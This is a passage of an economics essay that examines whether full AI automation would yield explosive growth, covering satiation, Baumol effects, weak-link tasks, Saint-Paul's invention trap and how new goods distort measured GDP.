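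Full satiation is hard to observe because goods have prices. A household stops buying cloth when the last yard is worth no more to it than what else the money would buy. As long as cloth costs something and other purchases are worth having, the household stops slightly short of all the cloth it could want. Saint-Paul notes that, if utility changes smoothly, nobody can be satiated in one good without being satiated in all. The exception is a want with a sharp limit, such as the want for refrigerators in a household with room for only one.

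### From one good to all goods

The evidence supports a modest version of the first premise. For many goods, demand eventually grows more slowly than prices fall, and for a few it almost stops growing. Total demand does not necessarily behave the same way.

If people spend the same fraction of their income as before, the income elasticities of all goods, weighted by their shares of spending, must average 1. For example, if a good that takes 20% of spending has an income elasticity of 0.5, everything else must average 1.125. However many goods have low elasticities, others must have elasticities above 1 unless people save more or work less.

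Historical price elasticities also describe a different situation from full automation. When light became cheap relative to food and rent, people could switch some of their spending to it. If machines made all goods cheaper in the same proportion, relative prices would not change, and the effect would be the same as a rise in income. The relevant measure would then be the income elasticity, which is 0.3 for light. If it stayed at 0.3, people with 700 times today's income would use about seven times as much light, and growth would depend on what they did with the rest of their money.

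## When spending moves to goods that grow slowly

As people spend less on light and cloth, they spend more on other things, and total growth falls if the quantity of those things grows slowly. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones, perhaps including many services, take up more of it. Vollrath illustrated the effect with two imaginary products, A and B.

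### Products A and B

Suppose productivity grows by 50% a year in making good A and by 10% in making good B. People start by spending half their money on each, and the economy's total labour and machinery stay fixed. Output then grows by 30% a year at first, the average of the two rates. Firms gradually move workers and machines from A to B, so the quantity of A grows by somewhat less than 50% and the quantity of B by somewhat more than 10%, but these differences cancel out in the average.

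Because productivity grows faster in A, A becomes cheaper relative to B. After ten years, its relative price is 4.5% of what it was. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much buyers shift towards a good when it becomes relatively cheaper. If σ is 0.5, a 1% fall in the relative price of A raises the quantity of A bought per unit of B by 0.5%.

After ten years, people with a σ of 0.5 buy 4.7 times as much A for each unit of B as they did at the start. But A's relative price has fallen to 4.5% of its starting level, so they spend about a fifth as much on A as on B. A's share of spending has fallen from 50% to about 17%, and output growth is 0.17 × 50% + 0.83 × 10%, or about 17%. After 20 years, A's share is 4% and growth is 12%. Growth keeps falling towards 10%, the growth rate of B.

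In general, the ratio of spending on A to spending on B after t years is

(1.1/1.5)^((1−σ)t)

The table applies this formula to several values of σ. The last column shows how much output could rise if productivity became unlimited in A but stayed the same in B.

| σ | A's share after 10 years | A's share after 20 years | Growth after 20 years | Limit on output if only A improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
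| 0.3 | 10% | 1% | 10.5% | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 17% | 4% | 12% | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 42% | 35% | 24% | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 30% | none |
| 1.5 | 83% | 96% | 48% | none |

With unlimited productivity, A needs no workers or machines. They all move to B, which doubles B's output. If σ is 0.5, unlimited A adds another doubling, so total output rises fourfold and then stops growing. In general, the limit is (1/b)^(1/(1−σ)) times the starting output, where b is B's share of spending at the start.

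When σ is 1, people buy more A in exact proportion as its price falls, so the share of spending on A stays the same and growth stays at 30%. When σ is above 1, spending shifts towards A until A makes up nearly all of the economy, and growth rises towards 50%. When σ is below 1, its exact value still matters a great deal. At 0.9, progress in A alone can raise output a thousandfold, which is more than 25 years of 30% growth would produce.

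### The effect of prices and the effect of income

A's share of spending will fall if the value of extra A drops quickly enough, so a falling share does not show that people have had enough of A. The same is true of British spending on light.

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models how quickly spending shifts between an automated good and a good in fixed supply. When automation makes the first good cheaper, people spend more on the second if θ, the elasticity of marginal utility, is above 1 for the automated good, and less if it is below 1. A constant θ of 2 therefore moves spending away from a good that grows faster than the rest, even though it lets growth continue indefinitely when all goods grow together.

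Rising income can also shift spending. If A and B became cheaper at the same rate, people might still spend a larger share of their money on B as they got richer, just as households devote more of their budget to travel and less to food. Economists call such preferences non-homothetic. Vollrath took manufacturing's shrinking share as evidence that people want some of every kind of product, which in the example means a σ below 1. But that share could also have shrunk because people favor services more as they get richer.

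Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, separated the two effects. They used a demand function in which, for any two goods i and j,

log(Cᵢ/Cⱼ) = constant − σ log(pᵢ/pⱼ) + (1 − σ)(εᵢ − εⱼ) log G

C is the quantity of a good, p is its price and G measures people's standard of living. The second term is the price effect, and the third is the income effect, which depends on a number ε for each good. When σ is below 1, people shift towards the good with the higher ε as they get richer.

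They grouped all products into agriculture, manufacturing and services, and estimated these numbers from household surveys in the United States and India and from postwar records for 39 countries, including Ghana and Taiwan. Income elasticities were highest for services and lowest for agriculture. Within countries, income effects accounted for more than 73% of the model's predicted movement of workers between sectors.

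Some earlier studies had put much more weight on prices. Many of them assumed that income effects fade as people get richer, but Comin and colleagues found no sign of this. In the rich countries of the OECD, spending on services relative to manufacturing rose with income about as steeply in the richer half of the data as in the poorer half. However, their three sectors are very broad, and they found large differences in income elasticity within both services and manufacturing.

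A shrinking share of spending on farm and factory goods is therefore weak evidence of a low σ. The distinction matters most for Vollrath's objection after full automation. If machines then made all goods cheaper in the same proportion, only the income effect would remain. It would slow growth only if output of the goods that rich people favour still grew more slowly than output of other goods.

### Nordhaus's search for faster growth

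If σ were above 1, spending would move towards the fastest-improving goods and growth would speed up. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, called this "growth euphoria" and looked for signs of it in American consumption between 1929 and 2012. He divided consumption into 89 categories and compared the change in each category's price with the change in spending on it.

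Over the whole period, the categories whose prices fell fastest lost a little of their share of spending. They should have gained share if buyers switched readily to goods that became cheaper. Six categories related to information technology, such as telephone and internet services, gained share in every period as their prices fell, but Nordhaus found no consistent sign of elastic demand among them.

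Nordhaus's test assumes that the goods whose prices rose were not also the ones people spend a larger share of their income on as they get richer. The results of Comin and colleagues cast doubt on this, because services have high income elasticities and, in general, slow productivity growth. Some of what looks like a low σ in Nordhaus's data may be an income effect.

Changes in spending shares reduced growth in American consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, but the drag depends on how far apart the growth rates of different goods are. If A's productivity grew by 5% and B's by 1%, total growth would fall by about 0.02 percentage points in the first year. With Vollrath's rates of 50% and 10%, which are ten times higher, it would fall by 1.5 points. A wider gap makes spending shift faster and each shift reduce growth more. If AI made some industries improve very quickly without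 affecting others, the Baumol effect would therefore be far stronger than any in the twentieth century.

Nordhaus also showed that demand alone could not make growth accelerate without limit. Even if people spent all their money on A, growth would reach 50% and stay there. Growth can rise further only if the fast-improving product is also used in production, as computers are, so that making more of it lets the economy produce still more.

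### Weak links in production

Baumol's reasoning also applies to the tasks involved in making a single product. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may depend more on what is essential and hard to improve than on what an economy does well. In their model, either machines or people do each task, and machines gradually take over more tasks. If machines go from doing half of the tasks to three quarters, the same number of workers have half as many tasks to do and can do twice as much of each. Output therefore keeps growing as long as the number of human tasks keeps shrinking. Growth can become explosive if machines take over every task in both production and research.

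Benjamin Jones, one of the three, applied this argument in a review of Davidson's report on explosive growth. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. Machines like this made corn so cheap that farming, once about half of GDP, now accounts for a couple of per cent. The cost of computation has fallen even faster, yet American productivity growth has not accelerated. Jones argued that work that has hardly improved, such as repairing windows or treating broken limbs, matters more and more.

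Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson replied that income would quadruple under a standard σ of two thirds, whereas Jones's figure corresponds to a σ of about 0.37. Both calculations hold the output of the other tasks constant. If the workers and machines that AI replaced could do those tasks equally well, output would triple on Jones's assumption and rise eightfold on Davidson's. An economy growing by 30% a year would reach these limits in about four and eight years respectively, so weak links would end explosive growth only after it had lasted several years.

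Charles Jones, the third author of the chapter, has since developed the argument with Christopher Tonetti in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They call the tasks that hold back production weak links and set the elasticity, σ, at 0.3. They base this on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, including a survey that puts the average elasticity at 0.3. Other recent studies they cite find values of 0.4 to 0.7. Nordhaus reviewed earlier evidence and could not reliably distinguish the elasticity for the whole economy from 1, the value at which weak links stop mattering.

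Computers are a more direct test. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, says an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms should be spending a growing share of their income on them. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of American business income rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. The fall supports a σ below 1, at least for the kinds of work computers have done so far.

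Jones and Tonetti calculate that, with a σ of 0.3, infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. They take cognitive work to be a third of the economy and, as in Benjamin Jones's calculation, hold the output of the rest constant. If all cognitive workers could move to the remaining jobs and do them just as well, the gain would be about 78%. The true figure probably lies between the two, because some workers, such as accountants who become electricians, may not be as good at their new jobs.

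By the same reasoning, a few tasks that machines can't take over could eventually limit growth. Suppose people do every task at first, and machines then become infinitely productive at 95% of them. If σ is 0.3 and all workers move to the remaining 5%, output rises about 72-fold. That would allow about 16 years of growth at 30% a year, after which the economy could grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples include running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

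Their simulations of the path to that point produce very different growth rates. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In that case, whether machines eventually do every task or leave a few to people makes almost no difference for most of this century. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in this faster scenario becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

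The historical pace of automation is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti measured it by asking a ChatGPT research tool which tasks machines had performed in each decade. If the true pace was half as fast, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones concludes more generally that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

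Weak links may also attract automation. *Data-Driven Automation* models machines that learn a task from the data people generate by doing it. When σ is low, the economy has to keep producing plenty of whatever machines do badly, which generates the data they need to improve. In the model, machines eventually take over almost every task, although the last ones take a long time. This result applies only to work that machines can learn from data, and buyers may want some services because a person performs them.

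### What machines cannot multiply

Vollrath's example assumes a fixed amount of labour and machinery, so the quantity of B can grow only through higher productivity or by taking resources from A. Full automation removes this limit because the number of robots can grow, so the quantity of a service can grow fast even if its productivity grows slowly. For example, if robots that cut hair never get any faster but their number grows by 40% a year, the number of haircuts can also grow by 40% a year.

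The robots might still differ in how quickly they can replicate. As Trammell points out, growth would fall if people came to prefer goods made by slowly replicating robots, and rise if they came to prefer goods made by faster ones. But, as Vollrath accepted, growth would not fall below the rate of the slowest-growing good, so it would stay explosive if even that good grew by 30% a year.

Benjamin Jones doubted that more machines would always give people more of what they want. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but a million more of them would not get anyone across town sooner and might cause traffic jams. Faster travel requires a new kind of vehicle. His objection is therefore partly about invention, which machines would also do in a fully automated economy.

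Some things might stay scarce even then. In August 2026 Trammell listed several that could hold down growth permanently:

- natural resources that producers need
- natural resources that people enjoy directly, such as beaches
- historical artefacts
- fast routes for travel and transport, such as restricted road lanes and cleared flight paths for private jets
- some aspects of governance
- the human touch

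Trammell put the chance that one of these will hold growth down at about one in three, a personal judgement rather than the result of a model. His claim is weaker than Vollrath's, because he means only that growth would not rise above about ten times its present rate. That is roughly the threshold for explosive growth, so some of the futures he has in mind could come close to it.

How soon a fixed good would slow the economy depends on σ and on the share of spending it takes at the start. Suppose that share is 5%, the good's quantity never changes, and the quantity of everything else grows by 30% a year. With a σ of 0.5, the fixed good takes half of all spending after 11 years, when the economy is ten times its original size and growth has fallen to 15% a year. After 20 years growth is below 3%, and the economy can never exceed 20 times its original size. If the fixed good starts at 1% of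 spending instead, it reaches half after about 17 years, and the limit is 100 times the original size. With a σ of 0.9 and a starting share of 5%, the fixed good takes about a century to reach half of spending.

Trammell and Korinek's version of the AK model with land in effect assumed that σ was 1, so land always received 5% of income and growth settled at a high rate. If σ is below 1, land's share rises towards 100% and growth eventually stops. Trammell and Korinek doubt that growth will stop soon. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income today, and their share is not rising noticeably. People also use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. If the supply of resources had been fixed, a steady share would suggest that σ is near 1. But mines and oil wells have greatly expanded the supply, so past experience is weak evidence about what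 would happen if it reached a limit.

Factories can run without beaches, artefacts and human company, so these would hold back measured growth only because people chose to spend their money on them. Trammell observes that a government could remove these bottlenecks by banning human labour and the renting of beaches and artefacts. People would then have to spend their money on goods that machines can make more of. GDP growth would become explosive again, but people would be worse off.

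## Whether enough new goods will be invented

Vollrath acknowledged that his argument might not hold if AI invented a new kind of product, C. People would then move some of their spending from A and B to C, and growth could stay high, at least for a while. The third premise of the objection is that such inventions will not come often enough to keep growth high.

Saint-Paul's *Secular Satiation* (2021) models an economy in which people can have enough of any single good but never tire of variety, so growth depends on whether anyone has a reason to invent new goods.

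### One good and no invention

Saint-Paul begins with an economy that makes one good and never invents another. Its people have the quadratic utility function u(C) = C − βC²/2, so they want at most 1/β units. They work a fixed number of hours and turn part of their output into machines. Each additional machine adds less to output than the last, so the return on machines falls as people build more.

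Suppose people discount future utility by 2% a year and machines never wear out. With 5,000 machines, the economy makes 1,000 units a year and another machine earns 10% a year. With 125,000 machines, it makes 5,000 units and another machine earns 2%. If people want only 1,000 units a year, they stop adding machines at 5,000, even though the return is still 10%. If they want 10,000 units, they stop at 125,000 machines, because the return on another one would no longer make up for the wait. They then consume 5,000 units a year while still wanting more.

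Growth ends in both cases, but people are satiated only in the first. The outcome can also depend on how many machines people start with. If people who wanted 10,000 units inherited the 500,000 machines needed to make them, they would stay satiated, although they would never have built that many themselves.

In the AK model of full automation, the return on machines does not fall, so people have reason to keep saving until they have enough. Saint-Paul's version of the Euler equation implies that the gap between consumption and the bliss point shrinks at the rate r − ρ. At a return of 50%, a household that starts at half its bliss point comes within 1% of it in less than ten years. If nobody invented new goods, full automation would soon end consumption growth.

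### The value of one more good

Saint-Paul then adds invention. There are N goods, each with its own bliss point, and people divide their total consumption C equally among them. Their utility is

U = C − βC²/(2N)

so it rises with N even if C stays the same. One unit of output spent on research yields γ new goods.

In a hypothetical economy with 100 goods, people are satiated at 10 units of each good (β = 0.1), and inventing a new good takes 100 units of output (γ = 0.01). The economy makes 1,000 units a year, so everyone is satiated and total utility is 500. If people consume 1% less for ten years, they save enough output to invent one new good. This lowers their utility by only 0.05 a year, because the last units of each good add almost nothing to it. Afterwards they have 101 goods and 9.9 units of each, and their utility is almost 5 higher every year than it was at the start.

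Close to the bliss point, halving a cut in consumption reduces the loss of utility to a quarter. A new good, by contrast, starts at zero consumption, where the first units are worth most. A planner who cared only about people's utility would therefore never leave them satiated. In the long run, the planner would keep inventing until consumption of each good, c, was no higher than the level at which

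(βγ/2)c² = ρ(1 − βc)

The left side is the utility gained each year by using one more unit of output for research. The right side is the value of consuming that unit instead, spread over all future years. With the numbers above and impatience of 2%, c is about 4.6 units, less than half of the bliss point. The planner would want people to have many more kinds of goods and much less of each.

### Why a market can stop inventing

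Companies invent for profit. In Saint-Paul's model, an inventor holds a permanent patent, but imitators can make the same good at a higher cost, which limits what the inventor can charge. Suppose the good costs the inventor 1 to make and imitators 1.5. The inventor charges 1.5, sells 10 units a year to satiated customers and earns a yearly profit of 5. If the research cost 100, the return is 5% a year.

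The economy that makes 1,000 units has 5,000 machines, and another machine earns 10%, so nobody will pay for research that earns 5%. Nobody wants more of the existing goods either, so output stays at 1,000 units, even though one invention would make everyone better off at almost no cost.

The market fails here because people keep buying a good they already have enough of when they have no better use for their money. The last unit is worth nothing to them, but its price still reflects what it costs to make. An inventor therefore has to pay full price for research resources and cannot tell from that price that nobody would miss the goods those resources now produce.

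Satiated customers would pay almost anything for something new, but an inventor cannot charge that much because imitators would undercut the price. If imitation cost a little over 2 instead of 1.5, research would earn more than 10% and invention would start. Saint-Paul's trap therefore depends on weak protection for inventors as well as satiation.

The same economy can also end up in two other states.

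| Long-run outcome | Return on machines | Number of goods | Units of each | Total consumption | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No invention, satiated | 10% | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Some invention, satiated | 5% | 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Much invention, not satiated | 2% | 1,250 | 4 | 5,000 | 4,000 |

The economy can reach the second outcome if it starts with more machines than it needs to satiate people. People save the output they do not want, so the number of machines grows and the return on them falls. When the return reaches 5%, research becomes as profitable as building machines, and companies invent new goods until satiating people in 200 goods takes all of the economy's output.

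The third outcome depends on expectations. People who expect many new goods also expect to have better uses for their money later, so they save more. Their savings pay for more machines, which lowers the return on machines and makes research relatively more attractive. Inventors then create the new goods people expected. If people expect no new goods, they save less, the return on machines stays high, and inventors do no research. An economy with 100 goods and fewer than 5,000 machines could have either outcome, and the model does not determine which expectation people will hold.

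In this example, the market produces slightly more kinds of goods than the planner, who would stop at about 1,080, because an inventor counts sales taken from existing goods as a gain even though they add nothing to society's total. With other numbers, the market could produce too few kinds of goods even when people were not satiated.

### Products that age

Demand growth can slow even if people have no bliss point, as in the model in Aoki and Yoshikawa's *Demand saturation-creation and economic growth* (2002). The model starts from the idea, which they explained in *Demand Creation and Economic Growth* (1999), that output of a new product grows fast at first and that its growth eventually falls to zero. Their book chapter on the model (2009) gives refrigerators, televisions, cars and personal computers as examples and attributes most of the slowdown to saturated demand rather than technology.

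Yoshikawa and Ando (2015), in *Product Innovation and Economic Growth Part IV*, conclude that production of a good always follows a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S. On such a curve, output D grows at the rate

b(1 − D/M)

where M is the ceiling and b is the growth rate when the product is new. If b is 60%, output grows by 30% a year at half of the ceiling and by 6% at nine tenths. "Always" is too strong, since British use of light flattened in the late twentieth century and then rose again.

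Saint-Paul notes that the S-curve in Aoki and Yoshikawa's model is not satiation in his sense. People in the model have logarithmic utility, so they would always gain from another unit of any good. The S-curve comes from a separate factor that raises the value of each product as it ages and then levels off. The model also takes the rate at which new products arrive as given, so it cannot show whether companies would invent too few.

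In *Firm Growth by Product Innovation*, Murakami (2016) models new products as the result of firms' choices. A firm's chance of inventing a product rises with its research spending and the number of products it already has. In the long run, the firm's revenue grows at the same rate as its number of products, however quickly sales of each product rise and decline. For example, if all products have the same life cycle and the number of launches grows by 30% a year, there are 30% more products of every age each year, so total sales also grow by 30% a year.

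To keep growth steady, the number of new products launched each year would have to keep rising. Ten new products add about 10% to an economy with 100 similar products but only 1% to one with 1,000. *A Model of Economic Growth with Saturating Demand* (Kunimune, 2011) likewise finds that steady growth requires new goods to arrive faster and faster. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) shows that growth as statisticians measure it can nevertheless continue when the number of new goods per year is constant.

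The historical evidence that growth depends on new industries is mixed. Yoshikawa, Tokui and colleagues (2000), in *Structural Change and Economic Growth*, compared growth rates with changes in the mix of industries. In Japan and the prewar United States, growth was faster when the mix changed more, but this was not true in the postwar United States. They suggest that the link holds only for young economies. Changes in the mix are also a poor measure of invention, because the mix changes even when people just buy less food and more of a service that has existed for centuries.

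### When machines do the research

Full automation would give research far more resources through the feedback loop between ideas and output that Davidson describes. Saint-Paul's research sector fits this loop well because it uses output rather than a fixed number of human researchers. An economy that doubles its research spending gets twice as many new goods.

Saint-Paul also finds that steady productivity growth rules out the outcome in which nobody invents anything. Satiated people would save the additional output, the return on machines would fall, and research would become profitable before that return reached zero. People can still have all they want of every existing good while companies keep adding new ones. If working hours are fixed and the number of goods keeps pace with output, this satiated economy grows exactly as fast as the unsatiated one.

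Once people have as much as they want of each good, explosive growth would require new goods to be invented very quickly, because total consumption would grow only as fast as the number of kinds of goods. Growth of 30% a year would require 30% more kinds every year, or about 700 times as many after 25 years.

Companies are less certain to invent that many under full automation than Saint-Paul's result suggests. In his model, escaping the trap depends on a falling return on machines, but in the AK model the return does not fall. If machines earn 50% a year, an invention that brings in a profit of 5 units a year is worth paying for only if it costs less than 10 units. If it cost 100, investors would buy machines instead, no matter how many already existed. A change in expectations would not help either, because saving more would not lower the return.

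Machines therefore have to become more productive at research relative to their other uses. If AI made every machine ten times as productive, in laboratories and factories alike, an invention would still take as much machine time as making 100 units of an ordinary good, but the return on machines would have risen tenfold. Automating factories before laboratories would make research even less attractive. AI could also cut the inventor's profit by making copying easier. If imitators could make the good for 1.1 instead of 1.5, the profit would fall from 5 units to 1.

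Cheaper research can lead to fewer goods in Saint-Paul's model. In the second row of the table, cutting the cost of an invention from 100 units to 80 reduces the long-run number of goods from 200 to 160. Companies start inventing sooner, when the economy has fewer machines, and savings then go into research instead of machines. The economy ends up smaller and can supply fewer goods. In the third row, though, the same cut raises the number of goods from 1,250 to about 1,560.

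Ideas may also become harder to find. Horii cites estimates by Bloom and colleagues that in almost all industries, research becomes less productive as knowledge accumulates. If the cost of inventing a new good doubled each time the number of kinds of goods doubled, research spending would have to grow by about 69% a year for the number of kinds to grow by 30% a year.

A government could get around low profits by paying for research itself. In a satiated economy, the taxes would barely reduce people's well-being, since they would give up only goods they hardly valued. Saint-Paul's trap is therefore a reason to expect private companies to invent too little, but it is not a fixed limit on growth.

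### Leisure instead of more output

People who have nearly enough may prefer to work less, as Vollrath expected. Saint-Paul examines this with a model in which people choose their hours, working until what they could buy with another hour's wage is no longer worth the effort.

He finds that the same economy can then follow either of two paths. On the "consumption society" path, companies introduce enough goods to keep people well below satiation, so rising wages remain worth having and people work full time. On the "leisure society" path, people approach satiation in each good, and their working hours shrink towards zero.

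If satiated customers would give inventors a return of 5% and people discount the future by 2% a year, the value of an extra unit of consumption falls by 3% a year in the leisure society. With wages rising by 1.8% a year, an hour's pay becomes worth 1.2% less each year, and working hours fall at the same rate. Output grows by only 0.6% a year, compared with 1.8% in the consumption society. Saint-Paul suggests that this might explain why Europeans work less than Americans, but he does not test the idea.

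Very fast wage growth has the opposite effect. If wages rise by more than 3% a year in this example, people keep working full time even as they approach satiation, because each hour of work buys so much more. This weakens Vollrath's prediction that rapidly rising pay would lead people to retire early, though this result depends on the utility function Saint-Paul chose.

Leisure has probably slowed growth already. In *Fully Grown*, Vollrath attributes most of the recent slowdown in American growth to more leisure, fewer children and the shift from manufacturing to services. In his comments on Davidson's report, he expected people to supply less capital as well as less labour.

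Davidson replied that people could work less without reducing output if AI systems took over production and research. Vollrath agreed in principle but doubted that this would happen within 50 to 100 years, because he expected the economy to shed labour much faster than capital. Davidson then pointed out that machines would replace the workers, so the economy would not need to shed any capital. Vollrath accepted that output would probably depend on machines alone eventually, but objected instead that households might choose to own fewer machines.

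Saint-Paul's economy without invention behaves this way. If its machines become twice as productive, satiated people can make the same 1,000 units with 1,250 machines instead of 5,000, so they let the number of machines fall. In his unsatiated economy, the same improvement leads people to build more machines, because they expect to spend the output on new goods. Davidson's reply therefore settles the question of labour, but Vollrath's point about capital still depends on whether enough new goods are invented.

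### Twenty-four hours in a day

The limited length of the day is the most obvious reason to doubt Saint-Paul's assumption that people never tire of variety. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1965 that people need time as well as money to consume things. In *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970), Staffan Linder reasoned that as people get richer, they have to fit more goods into each hour and so feel more rushed. Someone awake for 16 hours a day can watch at most eight two-hour films, even if films are free and a thousand new kinds are invented.

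A person who spends $60,000 a year consumes about $10 worth of goods and services per waking hour. If their consumption rose 700-fold, they would consume about $7,000 worth per waking hour. Someone who gave up working 1,800 hours a year would gain about 45% more free time, enough to absorb less than a year and a half of 30% annual growth.

Time is not the only cost of using things. Sun and Tian (2023), in *Utilization burden*, argue that satiation comes from the physical and mental effort of consumption, including preparation beforehand and tiredness afterwards. In one of their examples, utility is

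U = m − 0.02m²/q

where m is the quantity consumed and q is its quality, by which they mean how easy and harmless it is to use. The second term is the burden. A person has enough at m = 25q, so doubling the quality doubles the amount that the person can enjoy.

How close people eventually come to satiation depends on how steeply the burden rises. In *No pain, no gain* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, Sun and Tian show that people eventually move ever further from satiation if the burden rises with quantity to the power of 1.9, but ever closer to it if the power is 2.1. They chose these numbers for illustration, and no one could measure the difference with today's data. They also assume a planner who always picks whatever raises utility fastest at the moment, which may not be best in the long run.

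Even at a power of 2.1, growth could continue, because the amount people can enjoy still rises with quality. If quality improved by 30% a year, quantity could grow by about 27% a year. At a power of 3, quantity could grow by only 14%, so the burden of consumption would roughly halve the growth rate.

Better quality can also make an hour more valuable. A private concert can take the same two hours as a film at home, and chartering a jet already costs thousands of dollars an hour. Statisticians try to count better quality as greater quantity, so output could grow by 30% a year if each hour's consumption improved by that much each year. Machines could also free some time by shopping, cleaning and doing repairs, but they cannot speed up everything. Vollrath says he does not want dinner at a nice restaurant with his wife to be faster, because the time is part of what they are paying for.

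Many goods take up hardly any time of their own. People can enjoy a warm house, good clothes and music all at once, and a safer road benefits them without requiring attention. Health is the most important example, because a vaccination takes minutes and a longer life gives people more hours to enjoy everything else.

Vollrath accepted that health may differ from refrigerators, because people would probably always want to be a little healthier. He thought they might want this even more as they became richer, since a comfortable life is worth prolonging. He could therefore imagine people building robots without limit if the robots found new ways to keep them alive and well. This would still depend on invention, because spending more on existing treatments would eventually do little for anyone's health.

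## How new goods change measured growth

Measured growth might stay low even if companies keep inventing, because a new good pulls down the average growth rate if people spend a lot on it and its quantity grows slowly. Trammell argues that this could happen even when machines do all the work, and that people would be better off for it.

### Food and string quartets

Suppose an economy makes only food, and makes 5% more of it every year. Then somebody invents the string quartet. Once concerts are common, their number grows by 1% a year. Food output still grows by 5% a year, so people have all the food they would have had without the invention, and music as well.

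Output growth still falls. In Trammell's version of this economy, the utility from each good has a ceiling and θ is above 1, so people move their spending to music as food becomes plentiful. Output grows by 3% a year when half of all spending goes to music, and by 1.4% when 90% does. In the long run, growth approaches 1%.

If nobody had invented quartets, output would have kept growing by 5% a year. With growth four percentage points higher, output without quartets eventually doubles relative to output with them about every 17 years. As Trammell and Jones point out, output can therefore be any number of times higher in the world without music, even though people there are worse off.

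The example extends to a long list of goods, with the second growing at half the rate of the first, the third at one-third, and so on. If inventors stop after n goods, long-run growth is 5%/n, so an economy with ten goods eventually grows by 0.5% a year. People offered a choice between such futures should pick the one with the slowest growth, which has the most goods. Yet within any one of these futures, GDP would seem to track living standards well. Countries with higher GDP could afford more of every good, people would have less in recessions, and later decades would be better than earlier ones. The close historical link between GDP and living standards is therefore weak evidence that a future with faster growth would be better.

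Newer goods can grow faster than older ones. Semiconductors are much newer than music, and their output has grown far faster. Trammell gives two reasons why variety might still slow growth. Researchers who work on more goods have less time for each, so each improves more slowly. Producers also often learn by making things, so they learn more slowly while a good is still expensive and they make only a few. Both tendencies are plausible, but a new good that grew faster than average would raise growth.

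### A new good after full automation

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, adds machines that can do everything. At first the economy makes only good 1, and its quantity grows by 2% a year. Machines then take over production and also make it possible to produce good 2. People's utility is

U = ln x₁ + x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of the two goods. Another unit of good 2 always adds 1 to utility, while another unit of good 1 adds 1/x₁. Automation arrives when x₁ is 1, so at that moment the two are worth the same.

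For the next 14 years, machines get 30% better each year at making both goods. The two prices stay equal, so people keep buying one unit of good 1 and use all the extra capacity for good 2. By the end they have 66 units of good 2, and good 1 takes 1/67 of their spending. Growth has been explosive up to this point.

Progress in good 2 then stops, while the quantity of good 1 starts to double every year. Each doubling halves the price of good 1, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. Output therefore grows by 100%/67, or about 1.5%, a year, which is slower than before automation. Without good 2, output would grow by 100% a year.

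This result depends heavily on the utility function. With logarithmic utility, output always grows at 1/67 of the rate of good 1, so growth would still be explosive if good 1 grew by about 2,000% a year. If utility from good 1 has a ceiling, good 1's share of spending shrinks. For example, if θ for good 1 is 2 and machines become twice as good at making it every year, its share falls by about 29% a year, and after ten years output growth is only about 0.05%. In such cases, growth tends to zero even if the growth rate of good 1 rises without limit.

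The slowdown in this example would appear even if GDP were measured perfectly. Economists often complain that GDP omits some of the value of new goods. This happens when a good first goes on sale for much less than some buyers would have paid, as free software does. Here, good 2 first goes on sale at a price at which people are only just beginning to want it, so GDP omits none of its value.

### The order of events

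With the same utility function, output can depend on which good comes first. Imagine two economies that each start with one unit of good 1 and end with 1,000 units of good 1 and 66 of good 2.

Two economies end up with exactly the same goods but get them in a different order. In the first, production of good 1 grows a thousandfold before anyone invents good 2. All spending goes on good 1 until then, so measured output also rises 1,000-fold. Good 2 then raises it another 67-fold, to 67,000 times its starting level. In the second economy, good 2 comes first and raises measured output 67-fold. Production of good 1 then grows a thousandfold, but good 1 now accounts for only 1/67 of spending, so this growth adds just 11%. Measured output ends at 74 times its starting level.

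If good 2 then disappeared from the second economy, output would fall to 1.11 times its starting level, even though people would still have a thousand times as much of good 1. Trammell, who told Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity," illustrates this with an economy that invents quartets and later gives them up. It has as much food as an economy that never had quartets, but its measured output is lower.

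The order matters because real preferences are non-homothetic, meaning that people divide their budgets differently at different incomes. It would never matter if everyone had the same unchanging, homothetic preferences.

Statisticians could avoid the problem by valuing all goods at the prices of a single year, but the results would be even stranger. A transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949, and factories now make so many that at 1949 prices they would be worth vastly more than everything else people produce. In *What do GDP growth curves really mean*, John Wentworth nevertheless favours old prices for judging how strange the present would look to someone from the past, because ordinary real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has not transformed. Trammell disagrees with using old prices. If someone found a way to make caviar very cheaply and built a car that ran on it, output valued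 at this year's prices might grow enormously without life changing much.

Forecasts of explosive growth therefore depend partly on the order in which goods will appear. Two people who agree about everything machines will eventually make could still expect very different growth rates if they disagree about that order.

### New goods and the Baumol effect

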